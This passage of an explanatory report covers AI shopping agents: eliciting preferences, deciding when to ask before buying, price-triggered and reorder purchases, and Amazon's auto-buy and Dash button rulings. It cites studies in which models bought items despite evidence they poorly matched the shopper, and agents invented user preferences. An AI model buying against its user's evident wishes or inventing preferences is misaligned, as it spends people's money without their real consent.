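Compatibility is harder to check because the facts are often missing or buried in a product description. To build MemoryArena, He and colleagues extracted features from the descriptions and wrote rules about which ones go together. One rule accepts a 70-inch stand for a 75-inch television but rejects a 50-inch stand. They still had people inspect every chain and remove the invalid combinations. An agent buying a flash for Ana could compare the camera mount named in both listings. If either listing omits the mount, the agent should check with the manufacturer or ask Ana before it pays.

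## How does an agent find out what its user wants?

Ten items can form 1,023 sets. A user who spent ten seconds valuing each one would need almost three hours, and few people could say what a camera, a tripod and two memory cards are worth to them together. An agent therefore has to ask a few questions and guess the rest, which economists call preference elicitation.

Agents in auctions mostly rely on two kinds of question. In a value query, the agent asks what a set of items is worth to the user: "What is the most you would pay for the camera and flash together?" Ana answers $200. In a demand query, the agent quotes prices and asks which set the user would take: "The camera costs $90 and the flash $40. Would you take both, one or neither?" Ana takes both, because the pair leaves her a surplus of $70 and the camera alone would leave $30.

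A value query gives the agent a number it can bid, but people rarely put a dollar value on what they want. A demand query is closer to ordinary shopping and easier to answer, but it gives the agent less information. Ana's choice shows only that adding the flash to the camera is worth at least $40 to her. If the price of the flash rises to $85 and she then takes the camera alone, adding the flash is worth between $40 and $85 to her.

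### Building a list of values

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested language models as proxies in combinatorial auctions. They compared them with a method from Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes (2004), in which the proxy lists sets of items and what each set is worth to the bidder. Any other set counts as worth the same as the most valuable listed set it contains. The auctioneer uses these lists to work out who should get what, and each bidder's price for a set is its value on their own list. A set with no listed value is free, so a bidder who wants it asks for it, and the proxy finds out what is missing from its list.

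Suppose a sale includes a camera, a flash and a tripod, and Ana has no use for the tripod.

1. Her list is empty, so everything is free. The proxy asks whether she is content with nothing, and she says she would rather have all three items.
2. The proxy asks what all three are worth ($200), then what is left without the camera ($0), without the flash ($120) and without the tripod ($200). Only the tripod makes no difference, so the proxy lists the camera and flash at $200.
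3. The pair now costs $200, but the camera alone is still free, so Ana asks for the camera. After two more value queries, the proxy lists it at $120.
4. At these prices no set would leave Ana any surplus. She has nothing better to ask for, and the list is complete.

Ana has answered nine questions about three items. Asking about each of the seven possible sets would have been quicker, but the method saves questions in larger sales. With ten items, of which Ana still wants only these two, the same steps take 16 questions instead of 1,023.

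### A language model as the proxy

In Huang and colleagues' simplest design, a language model reads the conversation so far and the auctioneer's offer, then decides whether to accept on the bidder's behalf or ask a value or demand query. Their more advanced designs also guess what the bidder wants.

1. It starts with an open question. One proxy asked a simulated shopper which preserves she liked and how much she would bid. She named a sugar-free raspberry spread and a strawberry jam, at up to $10 for one jar or $17 for both.
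2. The model estimates the value of every set the bidder hasn't priced. The proxy multiplies each estimate by 0.75 but leaves the bidder's own figures unchanged.
3. The proxy sends the whole list to the auctioneer, who replies with a proposed set and price.
4. The model accepts or asks another question. The bidder's answers replace guesses, and the model revises the remaining guesses from time to time.
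5. After ten rounds, a hybrid version switches to the 2004 method and cuts the guesses by a further 5% each round. After 45 such rounds, only a tenth of a guess is left.

The 0.75 discount is meant to stop the proxy from overbidding. If the model estimates that Ana's pair is worth $240, the proxy reports $180, which is below the true value of $200. An estimate of $280 would still produce a bid of $210, above her true value. The discount can also make the proxy bid too low. A correct estimate of $200 becomes a bid of $150, and Ana then loses to anyone who bids $160.

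The researchers tested the proxies on nine groups of three simulated bidders. Each group competed for six electronic devices, six jars of preserves, or six scooters and bicycles. They measured efficiency, the total value of what the bidders received as a share of the highest total possible.

| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2004 method | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
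| Language model also guesses missing values | 4 |
| Language model also starts with an open question | 2 |

Letting the model choose the questions barely helped. The improvement came from the model's guesses and from the open question, which gave it more to base those guesses on. The hybrid eventually learned the bidders' values exactly, but it needed about ten more interactions than the 2004 method, so it suits a user who will answer five questions better than one who will answer a hundred.

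Efficiency measures the value of what people receive, not what they pay. Winners in these auctions paid the full value on their list, as in a first-price auction, so bidders would have good reason to understate their values, but Huang and colleagues assume that everyone answers honestly.

### What simulated bidders cannot show

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the proxies and played the bidders. It wrote a description of each bidder and then worked out what all 63 possible sets were worth to them. One bidder, Cecilia, was a digital artist who valued an iPad Air at $600 and Apple's best stylus at $120. To value the iPad with an older stylus, the model put the stylus at only $80, then took 10% off the $680 total because the stylus wasn't the best one, so it counted the same drawback twice. The experiment treated the resulting $612 and figures like it as the bidders' true values, which the proxies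 were supposed to discover.

The researchers found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash interpreted the descriptions similarly, and that repeated runs gave similar values. The models therefore gave similar estimates of what Cecilia would pay, but nobody has checked whether a real artist would agree with them. The proxy's guesses may also have been accurate partly because it was predicting the output of the same model it runs on.

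Real people are harder to question than simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then put 31 language models in the same role. The models gave complete information early, seldom showed real uncertainty and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. An opening question works well when a shopper replies with a price for one jar and a price for two, but a real shopper may say "something nice, not too expensive".

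Results also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that this choice alone changed agents' success on retail tasks by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

The people in these studies were acting out a task, so they had no reason to lose interest in buying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customer messages with real ones from 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. A language model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who went on to pay. Customers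 who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, it became too reluctant when playing customers who did buy.

Simulated bidders probably make tests of elicitation less realistic, because they answer every question, while a real user may close the app before the fiftieth. The interaction counts in Huang and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence of which proxy needs fewer answers than of how many answers a person would give.

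### Shopping from a description

An agent can work from a description of its user instead of asking for values. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent one of six descriptions, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo, but no spending limit. The agent discussed wireless headphones with a selling agent that had five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

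The researchers privately assigned each description a ceiling and checked how closely the estimates followed it. They also tried descriptions that didn't mention money, and buyers that had only a dollar budget and instructions to keep it secret. The table shows average estimates, each over about 60 conversations.

| Assigned ceiling | Description | Description without money words | Secret dollar budget |
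|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $222 |

With the full descriptions, the estimate rose by about $1 for every $1 increase in the assigned ceiling, and the agent shopped differently for a student than for an audiophile. But all six average estimates were too high, by a mean of $34, and only 58% of the individual estimates were within 25% of the assigned ceiling. Without words such as "tight budget" in the description, the estimate for the student was $142.

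The study doesn't show whether the agents bought the right headphones, because Alavi and Nozari scored the estimates and not the purchases. No real students or audiophiles took part. The researchers set the ceilings by guessing what such people would pay, so a close match means the model's estimates reflect the same assumptions. Those assumptions are not very precise. When the researchers wrote three different descriptions of a $300 buyer, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480.

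Alavi and Nozari were mainly worried that a seller could make the same estimates and charge accordingly. Removing every mention of who the buyer was from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed the buyer's ceiling. A secret dollar budget was much harder to estimate. Estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. A user who knows their ceiling is therefore better off stating it as a number, which gives the agent an exact limit and the seller fewer clues.

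### Wishes, orders and guesses

An agent never observes its user's preferences directly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that it has only stand-ins for them, such as the user's instructions, past behaviour and demographic details. Each can mislead the agent in a different way.

People often leave things out when they say what they want because they haven't thought about them yet. In a sample conversation from *ShopSimulator* (2026), a simulated shopper asks for authentic badminton shoes of any brand for up to 550 yuan. The shopper mentions preferring blue and white only after the agent offers a black-and-white pair. An agent can find out such preferences by showing the user two or three real options before it buys.

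Past purchases show what someone paid for, but not why. A purchase may have been a gift, a mistake, or something the user no longer needs. Even if the user loves what they bought, they may not want another. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, an agent bought its user a duplicate snowboard. Needs also change over time, particularly in a household.

Prices in an order history are easy to misread too. If Ana once paid $90 for a camera, her limit was at least $90, but it could have been $150. The purchases she decided against would reveal that limit, but a shop's order history doesn't include them. An agent can also misread the results of its own purchases. Suppose it buys the wrong filter and Ana keeps it because returning it would cost $8. If the agent counts every unreturned item as a success, it will buy the same filter again.

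An inferred personality is a guess from these other sources, so it repeats their errors and adds stereotypes. A graduate student who is usually careful with money may still happily spend $300 on headphones. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* warns that a badly designed persona can push a model into extreme behaviour. A personality profile may help an agent decide which products to show first, but it is a poor basis for a spending limit.

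### When to ask and when to buy

Suppose Ana's order history includes a flash that fits only one brand of camera. If she bought it for herself, the agent should choose that brand. If it was a present for her brother, the brand doesn't matter and another camera may suit her better. Choosing the wrong camera would cost her $15 in postage and trouble, while answering a question would take about $1 worth of her attention.

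If the agent is 80% sure, buying without asking has an expected loss of 0.20 × $15 = $3. That is more than $1, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is 0.05 × $15 = $0.75, so it should buy. In general, if p is the chance that the planned purchase is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Here the two sides are equal when the agent is about 93% sure. If a mistake costs only $8, the break-even point drops to 87.5%. For a $150 camera that the user can't use or return, it rises to 99.3%.

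The rule works only if the answer would settle which item Ana wants. If the agent is 80% certain and a question would reveal only a quarter of its mistakes, asking saves 75 cents on average, which is less than the $1 cost of asking. However unsure the agent is of Ana's taste in colour, a question about it is worth nothing if the shop has only one colour and she would take it anyway. The purchase must also be worth making. If the right item would leave Ana only 50 cents of surplus, the agent should neither ask nor buy.

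*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. The agent estimates how good its best choice is now, and how good it would be on average after hearing the answer. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the burden of asking. A language model lists what the user may want, assigns each possibility a probability, proposes questions and predicts the likely answers. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

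The method's main weakness is that the agent's probabilities can be wrong. An agent that claims to be 95% sure but is right only 80% of the time will skip a question that costs $1 and lose $3 on average. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for three GPT models and limited the number of questions. They found that the models chose worse questions with the method than without it.

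Some agents follow a fixed rule instead. The shopping agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) must ask when it has no relevant preference in memory, and may buy only if every listed feature suits the user. This rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for the stakes, so the agent would interrupt its user as readily about a $2 pen as about a $200 camera.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how a limit on questions affects agents' scores. They tested eight models with simulated users in customer service and shopping. With one, two or three questions per task, agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they reached with unlimited questions. Because agents scored fairly well without asking anything, the limit removed a larger share of the improvement that questions brought. Agents kept 49% of that improvement with one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

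Asking more questions didn't necessarily improve results. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they tended to find the ones with pointless questions more tiring, and question length made little difference.

In the shopping tasks, the bigger problem was that agents failed to ask about many of the user's requirements. Each user held back about seven, such as a size or a price limit, and agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of them. A version that checked each question against the user's earlier answers asked fewer pointless questions, but it sometimes skipped a useful one because it mistook the options on a product page for the user's preferences.

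### Knowing the preference is not enough

A user may want the final say even when the agent has found the right item. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine being a particular shopper and decide whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or leave it. Even in the most favourable cases, where the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, 37 of 63 judgments were against buying without asking.

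The 16 models in the study were much less cautious. When the information showed that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time. In 60% of the purchases based on weak product information, the model had noted that the evidence was missing or contradictory. Better elicitation alone would not have been enough for these models, because they already had the relevant facts and bought anyway.

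People also disagreed about when an agent should ask, so a single threshold won't suit everyone. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 30 to 40 of each person's judgments, and it predicted that person's other decisions about automatic buying with a median accuracy of 79%. That is a modest gain for clothes, where people allowed automatic purchases in only 25% of cases, so an agent that always asked would usually have been right. The model is more useful for hotels, where people allowed automatic purchases in 50% of cases.

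If each answer takes $1 worth of the user's attention, this training costs the user $30 to $40, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that buys often. The user may also have to repeat the training for each kind of purchase. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on either clothes or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time in that category, but only about 32% of the time in the other.

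## How does an agent buy for a household over time?

Ana regularly buys coffee, detergent and cat food. An agent that asked her about every purchase would save her little time, so she gives it a standing order to buy whenever a condition is met. This is usually a price trigger, met when a product becomes cheap enough, or a stock trigger, met when the household is about to run out.

### Buying when the price falls

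To use Amazon's auto-buy feature, a user opens a product page and asks the shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (Rufus until May 2026), to buy the item at a chosen price or after a chosen percentage drop. At the launch in November 2025, the user then had to tick a box marked "Auto Buy", according to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. The assistant checked the price every 30 minutes.

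When the price reaches the target, Amazon charges the user's default payment method, ships to the default address and sends a notification. The user can cancel for free within 24 hours. A request stays active for six months unless the user withdraws it. Only US members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, can use the feature. It covers only items that ship from Amazon's own warehouses (Volvoikar, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*).

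Alexa's auto-buy feature ignores coupons and promotional discounts, according to Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*. If headphones fall to $75 and the page offers a $10 coupon, auto-buy pays $75 where a person could pay $65. Engadget also advises users to allow for tax and delivery when they choose a target price, as a bidder must when setting a maximum bid.

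The limit on quantity is less certain because its only source is an anonymous user. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026), in *Amazon*, a post on the bargain-hunting site Slickdeals, lists a maximum of one unit and one active request per item, and 200 active requests in all. Amazon's guide to the feature, updated in November 2026, mentions neither the quantity limit nor the coupon rule. Engadget supports the post on the coupon rule.

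Amazon says that auto-buy customers save an average of 20% per purchase, but doesn't say what price it is comparing with. If it is the price on the day of the request, a saving is almost guaranteed, because a request for 30% off leads to a purchase only if the price falls by 30%. The average also leaves out customers who waited six months without the price falling far enough to trigger a purchase.

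### Why the target is below the ceiling

Suppose Ana wants a coffee grinder and would pay up to $100. Each week the price is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100, whatever it was the week before, and each week without a grinder costs her $0.80 in inconvenience. If her only instruction to the agent is to pay "up to $100", it buys immediately, because every price qualifies. It pays $80 on average, and it may pay $99 one week before the price drops to $65.

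At the right target price, t, buying now and waiting another week are equally good for Ana. Next week's price will be below t with probability (t − 60)/40. When it is, it will on average be halfway between $60 and t, which saves her (t − 60)/2. If next week's price is above t, she keeps waiting, which at the right target is worth as much to her as paying t. The average saving from one more week is therefore

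(t − 60)²/80.

This equals the $0.80 cost of waiting when (t − 60)² = 64, so t is $68. An agent with this target has a 20% chance of buying in any given week. It waits four weeks on average, which adds $3.20 for the inconvenience, and pays an average of $64 for the grinder. Ana's average total is $67.20, compared with $80 if the agent buys at the first price it sees.

If Ana would pay $150 for the grinder, her target is still $68. The ceiling affects the rule only if it is lower than the target. A change in the cost of waiting has a much larger effect. For prices between L and H and a waiting cost of c per week, the target is

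L + √(2 × (H − L) × c).

If Ana's grinder has broken and each week without one costs her $5, she should buy at $80 or less. If each week costs her $20, she should buy at $100 or less.

A target can also be too low. If Ana chose $61, the price would reach it in only one week out of 40. On average, the agent would wait 39 weeks and pay $60.50, for a total cost of $91.70, so she would do better to buy at the first price. With auto-buy, the request would also have a 52% chance of expiring after six months without a purchase.

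Price charts can lead users into this mistake. ShopSavvy is a rival tool that buys from several retailers for a $2 fee. Its help page, *How to Use Auto-Buy on the Desktop App* (2026), suggests a target near or just above the lowest price on record, which would be close to $60 for Ana. The lowest price matters less than how often the price comes near it. Engadget gives a better example, in which a $100 product repeatedly drops to $75 and is therefore a good candidate for a $75 target.

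The target should also rise as a deadline approaches. If Ana needs the grinder as a present, the agent should accept up to $76 with two weeks to go, $81 with one week to go, and $100 at the end. An auto-buy request, by contrast, keeps the same target until the user changes it. These figures assume that prices move independently from week to week, but many shops run sales at predictable times. An agent that knows a sale starts on Friday should wait for it even if today's price looks good.

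### Reordering before the cupboard is empty

For something the household uses every day, the agent has to order early enough for the delivery to arrive in time. The stock level at which it should order is the reorder point:

expected use during delivery + a safety margin.

Suppose Ana's household uses an average of 6 coffee capsules a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and delivery takes four days. Expected use during delivery is 24 capsules. High and low days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over four days is 2 × √4 = 4 capsules, not 8. If use follows a bell curve, it will be no more than 1.645 standard deviations above average 95% of the time. The safety margin is therefore 1.645 × 4 ≈ 6.6 capsules, and the reorder point is 24 + 6.6 = 30.6, rounded up to 31.

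To avoid running out before 99% of deliveries, the agent would reorder when 34 capsules are left. Keeping three extra capsules reduces the chance of running out from one in twenty deliveries to one in a hundred, which is worthwhile, at least for a product that keeps. With milk, a larger margin means throwing some away.

Late deliveries matter more here than a single day of high coffee consumption. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of one day, the reorder point for 95% cover rises from 31 to 36. Guests cause a similar problem because they raise consumption on every day of their stay, so low days no longer offset high ones. If consumption on all four days rose and fell together, the agent would have to reorder at 38.

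Price and stock triggers work best together. When Ana has 60 capsules left, the agent can wait for a very good price, but at 31 it should buy at any price up to her ceiling. Amazon's example of a combined instruction for its Scheduled Actions feature is to add a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the user hasn't bought any for two months. The second condition is a proxy for low stock. But because both conditions must be met, a household whose sunscreen never drops to $10 will run out. It would be safer to buy at $10 when there is room for more, and at any price up to the ceiling when the bottle is nearly empty.

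### What the current features do

Amazon's auto-buy and Scheduled Actions features differ in whether the user sees an order before paying for it (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026).

| Feature | What starts the purchase | Does the user approve each order? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-buy | A target price | No, but the user can cancel within 24 hours |
| Scheduled Actions | A date, or conditions such as price and time since the last purchase | Yes, at checkout |
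| Subscribe & Save | A fixed interval | No, but the user can skip or reschedule deliveries |

None of the three triggers uses a count of what is left in the cupboard. Volvoikar prefers Scheduled Actions because Subscribe & Save parcels sometimes arrive when nobody needs them. Users still have to notice when the schedule is wrong, but since October 2026, according to Amazon, they have been able to correct it in ordinary words, for example by asking the assistant to change a delivery to every three months.

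Subscription discounts can discourage households from cancelling products they no longer need. Amazon offers up to 15% off eligible subscriptions when five or more arrive in one delivery. Suppose Ana wants four products at $20 each, which cost $80 with no discount. If she keeps a fifth subscription for a $10 product she no longer uses, the 15% discount brings the whole bill to $76.50. An agent that only tries to minimise the bill would keep ordering the fifth product, which Ana would then have to store.

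### A pile of coffee

Suppose the agent orders 60 coffee capsules every ten days for a household that uses 6 a day. Then someone in the household starts working at an office with free coffee, and consumption drops to 3 a day. If the agent doesn't change its orders, it will buy 360 capsules over the next 60 days while the household uses 180. The 180 left over will have cost $90 at 50 cents each, and would last another 60 days.

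An agent that counted the capsules and reordered at 31 would handle the change much better, even if nobody told it about the new job. It would order every 20 days instead of every 10, and the stock just after a delivery would level off at about 79 capsules, up from 67.

If consumption doubles instead, the household soon runs out and someone complains. Nobody complains about a surplus until there is no room to store it, so the errors that last are mostly errors of buying too much.

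It is hard for an agent to count what a household has left because it usually has a record only of what was ordered. Shops use that record to estimate consumption. *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (2023) describes one model that predicts the next purchase from the dates of earlier ones, and another that also uses the quantities. If the second model estimates that a customer uses 2 ounces of shampoo a day, it can predict when the bottle will be empty.

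*GrocLM* (2026) gives a language model similar figures. For each customer and type of grocery, it calculates the average time between purchases and how much that time varies. It then averages these figures across customers so that the model can make a reasonable guess about someone with a short purchase history. The guess may still be poor for a household that differs from the average.

Gaps between purchases are also an unreliable measure of use. *Portrait of an Online Shopper* (2015) reports that buyers of a 448-nappy pack typically bought another after 42 days, while buyers of a 162-nappy pack did so after 30. That works out at 10.7 nappies a day for the large pack and 5.4 for the small one. Pack size doesn't change how many nappies a baby needs, but families with two children in nappies may choose the large pack, or some of its buyers may be small shops. The film *Frozen* on DVD was also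 among the most frequently repurchased items, with a typical gap of 12 days. The researchers put these repeat purchases down to gifts and small shops.

The same researchers suspect that many gaps of one or two months come from automatic orders. If so, an agent that learns from such data learns when other people's deliveries were scheduled rather than when they needed more. Ana's agent has the same problem with its own orders. Her history shows 60 capsules every ten days both before and after consumption halved, so a forecast from that history would repeat the schedule. To discover the surplus, the agent needs other evidence, such as a skipped delivery, a photograph of the cupboard or an answer from Ana. An occasional question would be worth the interruption, since each wrong order adds $15 worth of coffee to the pile.

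### What else changes over months

Some household needs change predictably. A baby outgrows one nappy size after another, but a standing order keeps delivering the same size. Amazon says its assistant will remember that a user has sons aged 5 and 8 if the user has mentioned it. Those ages will be out of date within a year, so an agent also needs to store when it learned them.

Other changes follow from an event, and the user never thinks to mention them. Someone whose doctor tells them to eat less salt may talk to an assistant about the appointment but forget about the monthly order of crisps. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants can infer such changes in simulated conversations, where an event implies a new preference before the user states it. But if an agent acts on such a guess and cancels the crisps without asking, it may deprive the rest of the family.

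Even a user who never changes their mind can receive the wrong thing, because the product changes. A manufacturer may alter a recipe, which matters to someone with an allergy. Or it may cut a packet from 60 capsules to 54 and charge the same, which raises the price per capsule by 11%. An agent that watches only the packet price will miss the increase, and one that orders a packet every ten days will now order too little. Auto-buy at least avoids one form of substitution. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* explains that each alert applies to the exact size, colour and configuration the user selected.

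Prices can creep up in steps too small to notice. A $24 packet that rises by 1% a month costs about $27 after a year. An agent that asks Ana only about increases of more than 5% since the last order would never ask her about these. It should compare the price with the last one she approved, and it would then ask in the fifth month. Amazon Pay, Amazon's payment service for other shops, has a similar rule for recurring payments that vary. The shop must offer the customer 10 days' notice of each charge, and a customer who accepts can choose to hear only about amounts outside an agreed range.

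The payment method can also change. Consumerist's *Amazon can charge any subscription to any card you have on file* (2016) describes a customer, Laura, whose main card had expired. Amazon charged her Prime renewal to a debit card also stored in her account. It had warned her months earlier that the first card was about to expire, but not that it would bill another one. She had agreed to the renewal, but probably not to having it charged to her debit card.

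A shared account adds another source of error because its order history mixes several people's tastes. If one person buys oat milk for a visiting friend, the agent may start offering it to everyone. Two people may also set up separate orders for the same detergent. Amazon's "not in the last two months" condition can prevent a duplicate only if both people buy through the account, so it doesn't account for a bottle someone bought at the supermarket.

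A price request can similarly stay active after the shopper no longer wants the item. Modern Retail raises the possibility that a shopper could put garden tools on watch, forget about them, and receive them months later. Auto-buy's six-month limit reduces this risk, and the 24-hour cancellation window helps anyone who reads the notification in time. A summary every few months, listing each active order, its current price and the total spent, would help users who miss the notification.

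### Orders that nobody meant to place

Voice assistants have placed orders that nobody in the household intended. In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had talked to her family's Amazon Echo speaker about a dollhouse and cookies, and that both had arrived. A television presenter in San Diego repeated her words on air, and viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Users could already require a spoken code for purchases or turn voice purchasing off. There is no good public count of how often accidental orders happen.

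Nanzo, in *Amazon shopper says Alexa added film beside a camera in their cart*, retells a recent Reddit complaint by someone who had left an instant camera in their Amazon cart. The shopper received an email saying that Alexa had added a packet of film, but said they owned no Alexa device and had never looked at the film. This is one person's unverified account. If it is accurate, the film still had to go through checkout, so the shopper could avoid paying for it by reading the cart first.

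Amazon's Dash button led to a court ruling on how much a buyer must know before ordering this way. The small €4.99 device could stick to a coffee machine or a washing machine. After choosing a product once in an app, the user pressed the button to order more of it. The user could cancel for free within 15 minutes, according to svlaw, an Austrian law firm's website.

An order through Amazon's Wi-Fi button might come months after the user had chosen the product. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports that the price, the delivery cost or even the brand could be different by then. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and won in a Munich court in 2018. Amazon argued that users received the details elsewhere, but the court disagreed. Stadler and Königseder explain that the court gave no weight to the notification after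 the order, because buyers need the information before they order. The details shown during set-up did not count for later purchases either.

On 10 January 2019, Munich's higher regional court upheld the ban. The ruling's headnotes, in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019), give two main reasons. German law requires an order button to carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and the Dash button did not. The seller must also state the main features of the goods and the total price immediately before the order. The court also struck out two of Amazon's contract terms. Under one, details such as the price and the seller might change on later orders. Under the other, Amazon could send a similar product of the same brand if the original was unavailable.

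*Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (Becker, 2019) reports that the court refused permission for a further appeal and that Amazon planned to contest the refusal. A commercial court in Vienna reached a similar conclusion about the Dash button and extended it to voice orders through Alexa. It objected that Amazon didn't give buyers enough information beforehand or make them expressly confirm that they were placing an order they had to pay for. VKI, the Austrian consumer association that brought the case, reports in *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021) that the decision became final when Amazon withdrew its appeal, and that Amazon had since dropped the buttons and improved the ordering process on Alexa.

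Neither decision settles whether a standing order with a language model agent would be lawful. A Dash user placed each order by pressing the button, while an auto-buy user acts only once, at set-up. The auto-buy user also names the price in advance, so a surprise about the price is less likely. But the German court objected to details that change after set-up, and that objection would apply fairly strongly to an instruction such as "keep us in coffee", which fixes neither the product nor the price.

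### How agents do over long periods

No published study appears to have followed language model agents as they bought groceries for real households over several months. Most tests of shopping agents cover a single session, as *Shopping Companion* (2026) points out. For example, the simulated grocery shop in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) offers two products in each of six categories, from tomatoes to coffee beans, and the agent never has to check what food is left from an earlier purchase.

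Longer tests rely on simulated users. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes a user whose diet changes over 20 tasks. She gives up spicy food and pork and develops a taste for Cantonese dishes and durian, but she always wants restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. The paper compares an agent that kept a running summary of her preferences, crossing out old ones, with an agent that searched a store of past records. The agent with the summary had a reward score 0.18 higher over the 20 tasks. In most cases, the second agent had stored the right information but failed to retrieve it. This result comes from one simulated user, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about households in general.

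How a simulation changes its users' tastes also matters. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* redraws each shopper's preferences at random halfway through and then offers the same products again. This isolates the agent's ability to adapt, since only the preferences have changed. But real people's tastes rarely change all at once. *HorizonBench* links changes in preferences to life events and bases their frequency and form on data from people followed over time, which is closer to what a household agent would face.

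*Shopping Companion* found that agents often failed because they invented user preferences or didn't check the product before choosing it. An invented preference may lead to only one wrong item in a single purchase, but in a standing order the mistake recurs with every delivery. If an agent wrongly assumes Ana likes a coffee that costs $2 more per packet, and orders one packet every ten days, she pays an extra $73 a year.

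*RetailBench* (2026), the closest test of restocking, has language model agents run a simulated store rather than a household. The agents must order goods, fill shelves and set prices, then adjust when the results come in later. They made some sensible decisions but could not keep the store running steadily over the whole period. They neglected important products and failed to follow up on their own earlier actions. Agents had similar trouble in MemoryArena's six-purchase chains, where they had to carry facts from earlier purchases to later ones.

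A household has far fewer products than a store, so its agent has less to track. But nobody records each cup of coffee the way a store records every sale, so it is hard to say whether an agent that fails in *RetailBench* would do better or worse with Ana's cupboard.

Companies have data from real users but have published little of it. Amazon says that the number of people using its agentic features has grown eightfold since the start of 2026, and that more than 400 million have used Alexa for shopping in the past 12 months, according to UA.News' *Amazon adds more than 100 shopping features to Alexa*, which cites TechCrunch. Neither figure measures how many people have a standing order, or how many of the resulting purchases they wanted. The share of auto-buy orders that users cancel within 24 hours would be a rough but useful measure of unwanted purchases, and Amazon presumably knows it.

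## Do agents get a fair price when they bargain?

Ana finds a used coffee grinder whose owner is open to offers. She would pay up to $100, and the seller would take as little as $60. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal, and an even split gives $80. But if the seller learns that Ana's ceiling is $100, he can hold out for $99, since she would still gain $1 more by accepting than by walking away.

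In a second-price auction, Ana can safely set her agent's limit at the full $100 because rival bids determine the price. When the agent bargains with a private seller, there may be no other buyer, so Ana can end up paying the full $100.

This problem is older than language models. The economist Hal Varian discussed the problems of electronic commerce in his 1995 paper *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. A buying program needs its owner's price limit to work, and a seller who learns that limit can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below it.

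An agent can reveal its limit without stating it, as the agents shopping for headphones did through their questions and reactions to prices. If an agent offers $60 and then $90, the seller could also infer that it will probably go higher. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller model trained to probe for such information. The seller talks to three buyers whose hidden budgets range from 40% to 115% of the list price. Every buyer has to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, because freely chosen first offers could immediately reveal which buyer has the largest budget.

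A good alternative protects Ana even if the seller learns about it. Suppose a shop sells the same grinder for $85. She then has no reason to pay the private seller more than that, so the agent's limit should be $85. Splitting the difference between that limit and the seller's $60 floor now gives a price of $72.50. The agent can also mention the shop's price to give the seller a reason to accept less.

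### An early test of agents against agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The buyer was told to get the lowest possible price, reject anything over budget, and reveal the budget only if necessary.

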